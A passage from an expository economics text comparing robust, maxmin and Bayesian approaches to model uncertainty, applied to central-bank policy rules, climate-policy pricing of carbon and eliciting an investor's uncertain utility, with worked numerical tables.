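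The data can also look reassuring or alarming depending on the rule. When Onatski and Williams allowed doubt only about the model's coefficients and lags, and used no prior beliefs, the Bayesian bank's expected loss was 25.9, slightly lower than if the baseline were right. Most of the alternative models were easier to control than the baseline, but the worst-case loss was still unlimited.

### Slow movements do the most damage

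The most harmful models in the set differed from the baseline at very low frequencies (in movements that take many years). In the baseline, the coefficients on past inflation add up to one, so inflation does not fade on its own, and a long period of excess output raises it persistently. The data contain few such episodes. The household in the previous section faced the same problem with average growth, which mattered a great deal to it but was hard to measure.

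Onatski and Williams then allowed uncertainty only about movements lasting 6 to 32 quarters, roughly the length of a business cycle. The worst-case rule became Taylor's rule, and its worst-case loss fell from 79.1 to 27.9. They conclude that earlier robust rules were probably aggressive because they overemphasised uncertainty at low frequencies.

The evidence for this is good but indirect. The paper's own worst-case rule was already slightly milder than the rule for a trusted baseline, so the paper did not first reproduce the aggressive rules and then remove the cause. In the Bayesian rule with prior beliefs, the response to inflation hardly changed, from 2.73 to 2.64.

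They had sensible reasons for leaving out slow movements. The baseline is a model of short-run fluctuations, estimated on data from which researchers had removed the averages, and the circles fit the simulated models poorly at low frequencies. But the omission makes the set small where the bank knows least, so a bank that adopts the milder rule is relying on someone else to have considered the long run.

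### When the least structured set is too strong

In *Avoiding Nash Inflation*, a Federal Reserve working paper first issued in 2002, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003) compare several kinds of doubt a central bank might have about its model. They use an economy from Thomas Sargent's account of US inflation in the 1970s, where they know exactly what is wrong with the bank's model. Unemployment averages 5% and falls by one point for each point of inflation above what people expected. Since people come to expect whatever the bank aims for, inflation cannot lower unemployment for long, and the bank would do best to commit to zero inflation.

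The bank does not understand this. It keeps estimating the relationship between inflation and unemployment, giving more weight to recent data, and finds that inflation seems to reduce unemployment. It therefore raises inflation towards 5%. When a run of shocks makes the trade-off seem to disappear, the bank brings inflation back down, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the bank currently estimates that unemployment equals 10% minus inflation, and the bank wants to minimize the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment. If it trusts the estimate, it aims for 5% inflation.

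- With unstructured doubt, an imagined opponent can add to unemployment directly, at a price. If the price is twice the breakdown point, the bank responds to the threatened unemployment by aiming for 6.7% inflation.
- With structured doubt, the opponent can change only the estimated coefficients. If the worst case is that each point of inflation lowers unemployment by only half a point, the bank aims for 4%, because inflation now seems less worthwhile.

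The two kinds of doubt have opposite effects on the bank's policy. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen simulated 4,000 periods under each approach and compared the average loss with that of a bank that ignored its doubts.

| Approach | Strength of the doubt | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its doubts | – | 1.00 |
| Bayesian | Estimated standard errors | 1.07 |
| Unstructured worst case | Price 6 times the breakdown point | 1.03 |
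| Unstructured worst case | Price 1.1 times the breakdown point | 1.64 |
| Unstructured worst case | Price 1.01 times the breakdown point | 2.52 |
| Structured worst case | Coefficients within 0.2 standard errors | 1.10 |
| Structured worst case | Coefficients within 0.25 standard errors | 0.79 |
| Structured worst case | Coefficients within 2 standard errors | 0.90 |
| Commits to zero inflation | – | 0.77 |

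Even a little unstructured doubt made things worse, and no choice of penalty would have fixed that. Structured doubt brought the bank close to the result it would have achieved by committing to zero inflation, though inflation became volatile. The Bayesian bank did slightly worse than the naive bank with its cycles, because its problem was not sampling error.

The best figure warrants caution. Widening the structured set from 0.2 to 0.25 standard errors reduced the loss from 1.10 to 0.79, so a bank that chose slightly too narrow a set would have been worse off. The researchers also knew where the mistake was, whereas a real bank with a wrong view of inflation might look for the error in the wrong place.

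### Four models of the euro area

Some central banks have several complete models, built by people who disagree. The set in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area* (Kuester and Wieland, 2005) consists of four models that the European Central Bank used. The models differ mainly in how far ahead people look and how long inflation lasts.

A rule designed for one model could do badly in another. The best rule for the most forward-looking model raised losses in the most backward-looking one by at least 220%, and made that model's economy unstable if the central bank cared only about inflation and interest rates. A rule that minimised the average loss, with a weight of 25% on each model, avoided such large losses and instability.

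Kuester and Wieland then looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss, which they call full insurance. They compared it with the equal-weights rule for banks that put different weights on stabilising output. They also calculated the implied prior, the weights on the four models that would make a Bayesian bank choose the full-insurance rule.

| Weight on output | Fall in worst-case loss | Rise in expected loss | Implied weight on one model |
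|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 17% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 9% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 7% | 6% | 96.1% |

Inflation is hardest to control in the model in the last column. The backward-looking model gets all the remaining weight, and the other two get none. Dropping those two should therefore leave the cautious rule unchanged, even though it would halve the set.

The farmer with a set from 0% to 50% was in the same position. That farmer plants a mixture, exactly as someone who believes the chance of drought is 50% would.

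Kuester and Wieland think a bank gives up a moderate amount for insurance. That seems fair for a bank that cares as much about output as about inflation, but the bank in the first row gives up 17% to gain 7%. Full insurance also leaves little room for error, since slightly increasing the weight the rule puts on last quarter's interest rate sharply raised losses in the backward-looking model.

The worst-case rule concentrates on one model partly because losses there are high whatever the bank does. In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is the gap between the loss in a model and the smallest loss the bank could have achieved there. Kuester and Wieland report a related measure, the extra variability of inflation that would do as much harm as using a rule other than the best one for a given model. With equal weight on output and inflation, this measure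 reaches 0.77 percentage points for the full-insurance rule and only 0.32 for the equal-weights rule, so the largest regret is higher under the more cautious rule.

They suggest a compromise in which the bank minimises a weighted average of its expected loss and its worst-case loss, though somebody still has to choose the weights. If a bank is almost sure of one of the forward-looking models but gives half the weight to the worst case, the implied prior is 50% on that model and nearly all the rest on the hardest model.

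### Sims's critique

Kuester and Wieland calculated implied priors because of an argument Sims made in 2001. He had two objections to maxmin as advice for central banks.

His objection of principle is that maxmin violates the sure-thing principle, and that most policymakers would change their minds if they saw the consequences. Someone who applies the rule separately to each choice can even accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money (a Dutch book). Suppose a farmer thinks the chance of a dry season is between 30% and 70%, and owns two tickets. One pays $100 if the season is dry and the other pays $100 if it is wet. Judged separately, each ticket is worth $30 in the worst case, so the farmer would sell each for $35. The farmer has then exchanged a certain $100 for $70. With a single probability, the farmer would have valued at least one of the tickets at $50 or more.

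Sims accepts that ordinary people may behave like this, and that a model of the economy may need to describe that behaviour. He objects to recommending it to a central bank, which should meet a higher standard than somebody buying a washing machine.

He does see a use for maxmin as a shortcut to a prior. People rarely write down a full set of beliefs, and a worst-case calculation can suggest a prior they had not considered. They should then ask whether they believe that prior, and discard it if it makes no sense. By this test, a euro-area central bank should follow the full-insurance rule only if it is at least 96% sure of one of its four models.

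His other objection concerns what the sets leave out. The studies he reviewed took great care over the coefficients of simple linear models, but he thought two other uncertainties were much more important:

- Nobody knew whether steady inflation has a lasting effect on output. The studies either assumed that it has none or used an objective that treated extra output as a bad thing.
- Nobody knew how easily an economy could fall into a deflationary spiral, in which interest rates reach zero and the central bank loses control of prices. The studies ignored the zero limit and the role of government budgets, despite the examples of the United States in the 1930s and Japan in the 1990s.

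Sims shows that economists can hide uncertainty about normal conditions when they write a model in terms of deviations from them, as they often do, and allow uncertainty only about the deviations. If Brainard's bank has $\bar a = 1$ and a standard deviation of 0.5, and $y$ is normally 4 but is now 5, the formula gives $x = 0.8 \times 5 = 4$. A bank that trusts its model for normal conditions applies the 0.8 only to the deviation, so it sets $x = 4 + 0.8 \times 1 = 4.8$.

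He also suspected a social reason. Economists hesitate to put probabilities on questions they dispute in public, so they assert their own side's answer and study uncertainty about something less controversial. A central bank with a "robust" rule then risks paying less attention to the disputed questions.

### The replies

In *An Interview with Thomas J. Sargent*, Evans and Honkapohja asked why Sims had criticised this work. Sargent replied that Sims thought it unwise to leave Savage's framework, and much more convenient to stay within it when expressing fear that a model is wrong. Sargent added that some of Sims's own early work on approximation errors had a worst-case flavour and had helped inspire the research on robustness.

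Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, describe a decision maker who refuses to put probabilities on a set of models to reduce it to one. They show that, in a common class of problems, this person makes the same choices as a Bayesian who believes a single distorted model. A robust rule therefore need not be irrational in any one problem, but the two approaches still differ because the distorted model depends on what the decision maker wants. In the euro-area study, the implied weight on the hardest model fell from 100% to 96% when the bank cared more about output, even though the evidence about the economy had not changed.

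Barlevy defends the principle more directly, noting that expected utility is also open to some kinds of Dutch book, so the choice between the rules depends partly on which flaws one minds. He also answers Svensson's complaint that very unlikely models can dominate a worst-case rule. If the bank has no probabilities for its models, he argues, it has no basis for calling the worst one unlikely.

This second answer is too strong for most central banks, which have some idea of what is plausible even if they cannot put numbers on it. Onatski and Williams relied on such an idea when they assumed that Taylor's rule would probably keep the economy stable.

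Barlevy's best example comes from outside economics. A hiker is exactly one mile from a long straight road but has forgotten in which direction it lies. Walking a mile and then following a circle around the starting point can take 7.28 miles. The path with the shortest worst case takes at most about 6.40 miles. No belief about the direction of the road makes this path the shortest on average, so Sims's test of looking for the implied prior doesn't work here. Many mathematicians still find the path a satisfying answer.

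The forest determines the hiker's set, since the road must touch a circle of known radius. Barlevy acknowledges that economists have no such circle and must choose both a baseline model and a distance from it. He suggests excluding models that historical data would easily reject, which is the purpose of detection-error probability.

None of these replies addresses Sims's complaint about omissions, and later studies did so only partly. Onatski and Williams added uncertainty about lags, shocks and data quality, but kept a linear model with no lasting trade-off between inflation and output. Their model reflects the zero lower bound on interest rates only through a penalty on rates far from their average. Kuester and Wieland used four quite different models, but left uncertainty about long-run conditions, such as the natural rate of unemployment, for later work.

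### Size and shape

The size of a set is how far its models can be from the baseline, and its shape is how far it extends in each direction. Brainard's bank shows why a larger size cannot make up for the wrong shape. If the range for $y$ is −8 to 12 instead of 1 to 3, the bank still raises rates by 2 points. But if the range for $a$ extends even slightly below zero, the bank does not act at all.

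*Four Types of Ignorance* (Hansen and Sargent, 2015) distinguishes two such directions in a problem about fine-tuning the economy that Milton Friedman posed in 1953. In one version the policymaker doubts the whole distribution of next period's outcome, and in the other only the distribution of the coefficient measuring policy's effect.

Relative entropy compares departures in different directions by treating two as equally large if data would expose them equally quickly. But the data are generated under the policy then in force. Suppose a bank believes that $a$ is 1 when it is really 0.5, and random shocks move inflation by about 1 point a quarter. If the bank has only ever moved rates by half a point, its mistake shifts inflation by 0.25 points each quarter. After ten years of data, the detection-error probability is still about 0.21, so the bank has good reason to keep the rival model in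 its set.

If the bank moves rates by 2 points at a time, the same mistake shifts inflation by one point each quarter and does 16 times as much damage, measured by squared error. Ten years of data from the new policy would reduce the detection-error probability to below 0.001, but the bank has to choose its policy before it has those data. If it sizes its set by the past 0.25-point errors and treats them as outside shocks, it leaves out the one-point errors that the new rule would cause.

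## Carbon emissions and sets sized before the data exist

A central bank finds out within a few years how well its policy worked. Governments deciding how quickly to cut carbon emissions may wait much longer, because the damage they most want to avoid would occur at temperatures no modern economy has experienced. Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2020), in *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change*, ask how much to emit in the meantime.

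### Rival models of warming and damage

Economists imagine a planner who chooses emissions for the whole world. Burning fossil fuels is useful now, but it warms the planet and leaves people with less to consume later. The social cost of carbon is the value today of all the future harm from emitting one more tonne, and a higher figure justifies a higher carbon tax.

The planner faces risk from random shocks within a model, such as year-to-year temperature changes, and ambiguity from rival models. The climate models in the 2020 paper predict an average of 1.72°C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon, but 5% of them predict less than 0.88°C and 5% more than 2.52°C. Economists disagree about the damage function, which converts temperature into economic loss. The planner also suspects that all of these models are misspecified.

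Hansen and Sargent call a model structured if somebody built it from a few parameters for stated reasons, as each of the rival climate models was. An unstructured model only has to be statistically close to a structured one. In an unstructured model, the climate's response to carbon might drift up for 20 years and then down, though nobody has a theory of why it would.

Their earlier work on saving and share prices used one baseline model and treated every other model as an unstructured alternative near it. With a list of structured models, the planner can consider a distant climate model without also including every unstructured model that is equally far away.

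### A separate price for each layer

The planner's imagined opponent now has two ways to do harm, and pays a different price for each. In a one-period version, the opponent first distorts the probabilities within each structured model $j$ at a price $\theta_m$, and the saver's multiplier formula gives the plan's value under that model, $V_j$. The opponent then changes the weights on the models from their baseline values $\pi$ to $\omega$, at a price $\theta_a$:

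$$V = \min_\omega \Big\{ \sum_j \omega_j V_j + \theta_a R(\omega, \pi) \Big\}.$$

Both steps lead to exponential tilting, so the worst-case weight on model $j$ is proportional to $\pi_j e^{-V_j/\theta_a}$.

Suppose a plan yields a utility of 1 if warming does little harm and 0 if it does serious harm. The chance of serious harm is 25% under a mild model and 75% under a severe one, and the planner starts with equal weights on the two.

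| Price of changing weights, $\theta_a$ | Price of distorting each model, $\theta_m$ | Worst-case weight on the severe model | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Infinite | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0.50 | 0.407 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 0.73 | 0.440 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.354 |

A low $\theta_a$ moves weight towards the severe model, while a low $\theta_m$ makes both models more pessimistic. A planner who thinks the models are crude but sees no reason to favour the more severe ones could combine a low $\theta_m$ with a high $\theta_a$.

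### How the prices were chosen

In their 2020 calculations, Barnett and colleagues set $\theta_m$ to infinity, which removes misspecification, and $\theta_a$ to 1/4000 "for sake of illustration". They gave equal weight to two damage functions. One is close to an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus, with a loss of about 2% at 3°C of warming, and the other becomes much steeper at high temperatures.

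The worst-case weight on the steep function stays at 50% for the first 50 years and reaches 58% after a century. The two functions agree at low temperatures, so at first the opponent gains almost nothing by changing the weights.

They also tried a version in which warming slows economic growth instead of reducing consumption directly. Keeping $\theta_a$ the same would have produced a very different distortion, so they raised it to 1/175, about 23 times its earlier value, which kept the relative entropy after 100 years near 0.19.

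*Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy* (Barnett, Brock and Hansen, 2021) uses both prices. It combines 9 models of how long carbon stays in the air with 16 models of how temperature responds to it, giving 144 equally weighted climate models. It also includes 20 damage functions, each with a baseline probability of 5%.

With $\theta_a$ at 0.01, the worst-case weights raise average warming by about 0.26°C per trillion tonnes. The paper treats this as reasonable because the weights are still spread over many models rather than concentrated on the most extreme ones. It also examines the worst-case probabilities of the 20 damage functions with $\theta_m$ at 5, 1 and 0.3. It calls the result for 0.3 "arguably extreme" and finds the other two harder to dismiss.

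The division into layers was a choice. Rival damage functions came under the ambiguity price in the 2020 paper and under the misspecification price in the 2021 paper, although in both they were a short list of named functions.

The latest paper, *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026), reports results for several settings of the prices rather than trying to find correct values. Barnett, Brock and colleagues see "little reason to commit to specific 'calibrated' values" because the prices describe society's aversion to uncertainty, which they don't think researchers should dictate.

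### Effects on emissions and research

| Version of the model | Prices | Change in emissions | Change in the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, warming slows growth | $\theta_a$ = 1/175, $\theta_m$ infinite | 42% lower | 71% higher |
| 2021, 20 damage functions | $\theta_a$ = 0.01, $\theta_m$ = 1 | About 20% lower | 20% to 30% higher |

In the first row, the initial social cost of carbon rises from $240 to $411 per tonne. Barnett and colleagues attribute $209 of the $411 to uncertainty. This is more than the $171 rise because the cautious planner also emits less, which reduces the harm from an extra tonne even under the baseline probabilities. Barnett and colleagues consider the growth version extreme because it applies evidence from poor, hot countries to the whole world.

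The 2026 model adds research into a technology that would end carbon emissions. In a version with a technological breakthrough but no sudden news about damages, Barnett and colleagues find that emissions fall only modestly as the planner becomes more distrustful, but research spending changes a lot.

| Price of relative entropy | Research spending, relative to a planner who trusts the baseline |
|---|---|
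| Infinite | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 |
| 0.008 | 2.7 |
| 0.007 | 2.1 |

A more distrustful planner expects a breakthrough to come later, which makes research less attractive. But the planner also values a breakthrough more, because it would remove a large source of uncertainty. The second effect is stronger until distrust becomes so great that success seems almost impossible.

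A planner with a price of 0.1 and one with a price of 0.007 therefore spend nearly the same on research. We can't tell whether a "more cautious" planner should spend more or less unless we know roughly how large the set of models already is.

### Why detection fails for damages

The planner in the 2021 model learns which damage function is correct when warming reaches an unknown point between 1.5°C and 2°C. The table uses that paper's parameters to calculate the economic loss under the mildest and steepest functions, assuming the planner learns this at 2°C.

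| Warming | Loss under the mildest function | Loss under the steepest function |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1°C | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2°C | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2.5°C | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| 3°C | 2.0% | 17.0% |

The two functions are identical up to 2°C, so any data collected before warming reaches 2°C are equally probable under both. The likelihood ratio is therefore always 1, and the detection-error probability $p$ is 0.5, however long the record is.

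A function ten times as steep as the steepest one would mean a loss of 81% at 3°C, and its $p$ would also be 0.5. If the planner admits every model with a $p$ of at least 0.10, the set has no upper limit on steepness. The household that doubted its growth forecast didn't have this problem, because it could have detected much slower growth in the data it already had.

Barnett and colleagues can still calculate a relative entropy because they measure the distance between two weightings of the damage functions, not between two predictions about past data. But this distance has no connection to evidence. With 20 equally likely functions, it cannot exceed ln 20, or about 3.0, which is its value when the steepest function has all the weight. The radius that matched $p = 0.10$ in the equity-premium study was 3.3, so using it for the damage functions would allow every possible weighting.

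The evidence that could shrink the set also arrives late. On the planner's path in the 2021 model, warming doesn't reach 1.5°C for 50 to 75 years, and it takes even longer if the planner is more cautious. The planner has to choose decades of emissions before then. In the 2026 model, median emissions fall by 10% to 12% once the evidence arrives.

### Where detection still works

The method is more useful for the climate models, whose predictions differ for warming that has already happened. In the 2021 model, yearly noise has a standard deviation of 2.23°C per trillion tonnes, so the worst-case shift of 0.26 is about 0.12 standard deviations a year. Under the formula for a constant shift, a century of data gives a $p$ of about 0.28, and $p$ would take nearly 500 years to fall to 0.10. A $\theta_a$ of 0.01 is modest by this standard.

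This calculation uses only the temperature record. Climate scientists also have physics and other evidence, but they have still learned slowly. Barnett and colleagues left learning out of their model partly because Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker had written in 2007 that the range of climate projections had not narrowed appreciably in 30 years.

For economic growth, by contrast, data are plentiful and the chosen $\theta_m$ looks too low. Barnett and colleagues report that if $\theta_m = 5$ also applied to doubts about growth, the worst-case model would shift the shock to productivity growth by 0.715 standard deviations in every period. After 50 periods, $p$ would be below 0.01. At $\theta_m = 1$, the value behind their main results, the shift would be five times as large.

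They acknowledge that a reader might reject these penalties as too extreme on this evidence, and they leave doubts about growth out of the main calculation. Yet the same $\theta_m$ of 5 has a negligible effect on the climate forecast, so one penalty can't suit both kinds of doubt. A planner could use detection to set separate penalties for growth and climate sensitivity, but would need another method for damages.

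### Inspecting the worst case

The alternative used in these papers goes back to the statistician Irving Good. He argued in 1952, in a passage Hansen and Sargent quote, that a worst-case rule is reasonable if and only if the worst-case prior is reasonable "according to your body of beliefs". The researcher picks a penalty for departing from the baseline model, calculates the worst-case probabilities and shows them to people who can judge them. If the probabilities look absurd, the penalty is too low. Sims recommended much the same test to central banks.

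Inspecting the worst-case probabilities is easier than choosing the penalty directly, because a climate economist can have a view on whether the steepest damage function deserves a probability of 10% or 30%. Inspection also works when a penalty can't be carried from one model to another. When Barnett and colleagues added green technology to their 2021 model, they doubled $\theta_a$ to 0.02 so that the worst-case climate probabilities would look about the same as before.

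It is reasonable to ask whether the worst-case probabilities are believable, even though Barnett and colleagues say that they are not the planner's beliefs, because people can often reject a probability as absurd without having one of their own. For example, a farmer with no forecast could still refuse to plan for a 99% chance of drought.

A more serious problem is that mild-looking probabilities can produce a drastic policy. In the 2020 paper, the worst-case weight on the steep damage function never exceeded 58% in the first century, yet emissions and the social cost of carbon were close to those of a planner who was certain of the steep function from the start. This happened because the worst case combined the two doubts, raising climate sensitivity most where damages were steep. The 58% alone doesn't reveal this, so the joint probabilities and the resulting policy need inspecting too.

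The worst-case probabilities also depend on what the planner does. They become more pessimistic as emissions accumulate, even if nobody learns anything new about damages. Barnett and colleagues say this makes them hard to interpret as a prior in Good's sense. In principle, one can calculate a proper worst-case prior by letting the opponent choose first and the planner respond, as long as changing the order doesn't change the value of the game.

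Finally, inspection can't reveal what is missing from the list. The opponent can move weight among the 20 damage functions but can't add another, because the baseline gives every other function zero probability. Even when the penalty is close to zero, the planner who gets the news at 2°C never prepares for a loss of more than 17% at 3°C. The researchers who drew up the list set that limit and describe their damage functions as ad hoc. A reader who thinks a loss of 30% is possible in that case would have to object to the list, since no choice of $\theta_m$ would include it.

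## Sets of utility functions for an investor unsure of preferences

The planner in the climate models knows how bad each loss would be, but not how likely it is. An investor can have the opposite problem. A financial adviser and a client may agree on the probabilities of each portfolio's returns without being able to say exactly how much risk the client should take, which leaves them with one model and many possible utility functions.

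Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, consider every utility function consistent with the preferences an investor has revealed, for example by choosing one lottery over another. They select the portfolio with the highest worst-case expected utility over this set. Researchers call this approach preference robust optimisation.

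### A portfolio chosen from a few answers

Suppose the client will end up with $0, $50,000 or $100,000. Give $0 a utility of 0 and $100,000 a utility of 1, and write $v$ for the unknown utility of $50,000.

| Portfolio | Chance of $100,000 | Chance of $50,000 | Chance of $0 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.7 |
| Mixture | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.4 + 0.5$v$ |
| Bonds | 0% | 100% | 0% | $v$ |

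Shares are best if $v$ is below 0.6, the mixture between 0.6 and 0.8, and bonds above 0.8. To narrow the range, the adviser asks whether the client would rather have $50,000 for sure or a 75% chance of $100,000. A client who takes the sure amount must have a $v$ of at least 0.75. The adviser then repeats the question with an 87.5% chance, and the client again takes the sure amount.

| What the adviser knows | Range of $v$ | Shares, at worst | Mixture, at worst | Bonds, at worst | Choice |
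|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More money is better | 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | Shares |
| The client is also risk averse | 0.5 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Shares |
| First answer | 0.75 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.775 | 0.75 | Mixture |
| Second answer | 0.875 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.838 | 0.875 | Bonds |

The less the adviser knows about the client's preferences, the riskier the portfolio the rule recommends, whereas the farmer's choices became safer as the set grew. A risk-averse person's utility function is concave, so it never falls below the straight line from 0 at the lowest amount to 1 at the highest. That line is the utility function of someone who doesn't mind risk, and it is therefore the worst case for every portfolio. So an adviser who knows only that the client is risk averse will pick the portfolio with the highest expected payoff.

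This can be costly. If $v$ is really 0.9, and utility rises in a straight line between the three amounts, the client would value the shares the same as $38,900 for sure, but could have had $50,000 from bonds.

### What fixes the size of the set

The adviser can start by restricting the shape of the utility function. Armbruster and Delage allow for clients who are risk averse, who have S-shaped utility functions (risk averse over gains but risk-seeking over losses), or who are prudent, which leads them to save more when the future is riskier. Later studies often also limit how steep the function can be.

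Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, object that advisers often lack reliable information about the shape of an investor's utility function, and that assuming the wrong shape biases the result. They assume only that more money is never worse. They approximate the function with straight segments and track how much utility could increase over each one. Each answer the investor gives rules out part of the set of possible increases.

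The set shrinks fastest when the adviser chooses questions well. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, find the amount at which the remaining utility functions differ most, then ask a question that halves the range of possible utilities there. In their example, amounts run from 0 to 1, and the utility function is concave with a slope of at most 10. If 1 stands for $100,000, the range is widest at $10,000, where utility could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. The adviser therefore asks the client to choose between $10,000 for sure and a 55% chance of $100,000.

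The client in the example takes the sure amount, which removes half the area between the highest and lowest possible utility curves. A question about $70,000, which an older method might have picked at random, would have removed only a sixth.

The second question is also about $10,000, now against a 77.5% chance, and this client would take the gamble. This answer narrows the utility of $10,000 to within 0.225, but the functions still differ by 0.44 at about $12,900, so the third question is about that amount.

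Chen and colleagues prove that the set eventually shrinks to the client's true utility function. Their formula guarantees that every remaining function is within 0.1 of the true one after about 4,400 answers. The set should usually shrink much faster than this loose bound, but clients have limited patience and their answers may get worse as the questions go on. The adviser will therefore normally have to choose a portfolio before the set has narrowed to a single function.

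The proof also assumes that the client never makes a mistake. Suppose $v$ is really 0.7, but the client wrongly takes $50,000 over the 75% chance of $100,000. The adviser then rules out everything below 0.75. After four more answers, all correct, the range is 0.75 to 0.766, which looks precise but excludes the true value. More questions can't fix this, because the method never restores a function it has removed.

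The adviser may instead have a best guess, called a nominal utility function, and include everything near it. Wu and Xu (2022), in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, measure nearness by the Kantorovich distance. For utility functions that run from 0 to 1, this is the area between the two curves:

$$d_K(u, u_0) = \int_0^1 |u(x) - u_0(x)|\,dx,$$

where $u_0$ is the nominal function and amounts of money also run from 0 to 1. The set contains every concave function, with a limit on its slope, whose distance from $u_0$ is at most some radius $r$.

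If our client's nominal $v$ is 0.75 and the utility curves are straight between the three amounts, the distance to another value of $v$ is half the difference between the two values. A radius of 0.05 therefore allows values from 0.65 to 0.85, and a client following the maxmin rule chooses the mixture. If the radius is above 0.075, the client chooses shares instead.

The radius has no obvious connection to evidence. Relative entropy indicates how much evidence it takes to tell two models apart, but the area between two utility curves doesn't indicate how much it takes to tell the curves apart. One well-chosen question could separate two curves that are very close together.

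To limit conservatism, Zhang and colleagues take a central member of the set as the nominal utility function and let the adviser adjust how far the worst case may move from it, which can differ by direction. The adviser can then control the caution more finely, but the client's answers do not determine how much caution to use.

### The scaling problem

A set of utility functions has a further problem that a set of probability models does not. Suppose two utility functions score options A and B as follows.

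| | First utility | Second utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Option B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Option A, with the second utility doubled | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Option B, with the second utility doubled | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The maxmin rule picks B at first, but picks A after we double the second utility. Doubling doesn't change the preferences that the second utility represents, since B is still better than A under it. As Wu and Xu point out, $u$ and $100u$ describe the same person. Adding a constant can also reverse the choice. If we add 0.2 to the second utility instead of doubling it, A's worst case is 0.6 and B's is still 0.5, so the rule again picks A.

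Probabilities must add up to 1, so a doubled probability distribution is no longer a probability distribution. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, all the models in the set also share one utility function. Doubling that function doubles the value of every act under every model, so the ranking of acts stays the same. The penalty θ did depend on the units of utility, but rescaling θ corrected for that. In a set of utility functions, each function has its own unit, so a single rescaling cannot correct for all of them.

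The adviser could avoid the problem by recommending one portfolio over another only if it has higher expected utility under every function in the set. Armbruster and Delage propose a similar approach, in which a portfolio must meet certain constraints under every function. But A has higher expected utility under one of the two functions and B under the other, so the adviser's rule would not choose between them. To choose by the worst case instead, the adviser has to put the functions on a common scale.

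### Fixing two reference outcomes

The usual remedy is to choose two outcomes, $x_0$ and $x_1$, that every utility function ranks in the same order, and to rescale each function so that the worse outcome scores 0 and the better one scores 1:

$$\hat u(x) = \frac{u(x) - u(x_0)}{u(x_1) - u(x_0)}.$$

Doubling $u$ or adding a constant to it now has no effect, because we set the utility of $0 to 0 and the utility of $100,000 to 1.

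*Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) fixes the utilities of the lowest and highest amounts in this way and notes that this does not affect the preferences. That is true of each function separately, but the choice of reference outcomes does affect the worst case over a set. Suppose the adviser knows only that the client is risk averse, and fixes the utilities of $0 and $50,000 instead of $0 and $100,000. Every score in the first example is then divided by $v$, so shares score 0.7/$v$, the mixture scores 0.4/$v$ + 0.5 and bonds score 1. The worst case now occurs at the highest $v$ instead of the lowest.

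| Outcomes fixed at 0 and 1 | Shares, at worst | Mixture, at worst | Bonds, at worst | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 and $100,000 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Shares |
| $0 and $50,000 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Bonds |

The set of possible preferences is the same in both rows, but the rule selects the riskiest portfolio in the first and the safest in the second. Fixing the utility of an outcome removes all doubt about that utility, so the rule favours portfolios that pay the reference outcomes. Shares pay only $0 or $100,000, and bonds pay exactly $50,000.

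This remedy therefore assumes that the difference between the two reference outcomes matters equally under every utility function in the set. That is a strong assumption if the functions belong to different people, such as the stakeholders whom Wu and Xu mention as one source of doubt about utility. Going from $0 to $50,000 may matter much more to someone in debt than to someone with large savings.

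Castagnoli, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2003), in *Expected Utility with Multiple Priors*, worked out what this assumption implies for choices. For a reference set $X$, they ask when a person ranks options by their minimum utility over a family of utility functions that all agree on $X$. The main condition is that mixing two options with the same member of $X$, in the same proportions, never reverses a preference between them. They also assume a version of uncertainty aversion and that every option ranks between two members of $X$.

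When $X$ contains the constant acts, the condition on mixing is Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence, and their maxmin rule is a special case of the theorem. Choosing reference outcomes therefore means making a claim about the client's behaviour. An adviser could test that claim by checking whether mixing those outcomes into the options ever reverses the client's choices.

### Taking the lowest certainty equivalent

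The other main remedy is to compare amounts of money instead of utilities. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person values the same as the gamble. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, rank a gamble $p$ by its lowest certainty equivalent over a set $W$ of utility functions:

$$V(p) = \inf_{u \in W} u^{-1}\big(E_p[u]\big).$$

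For example, suppose someone thinks an even chance of $0 or $10,000 is worth somewhere between $3,500 and $4,500 to them. Under this rule, they would pay at most $3,500 for it.

Rescaling $u$ doesn't change the sure amount that matches the gamble. If we replace $u$ by $au + b$, with $a$ positive, the expected utility of the gamble and the utility of each sure amount change in the same way.

Suppose again that our client's utility is a straight line between the three amounts and that the adviser knows only that the client is risk averse. The lowest certainty equivalent is $35,000 for shares, $45,000 for the mixture and $50,000 for bonds, so under the rule the adviser chooses bonds. If the client in fact doesn't mind risk, that choice costs $20,000 in expected payoff.

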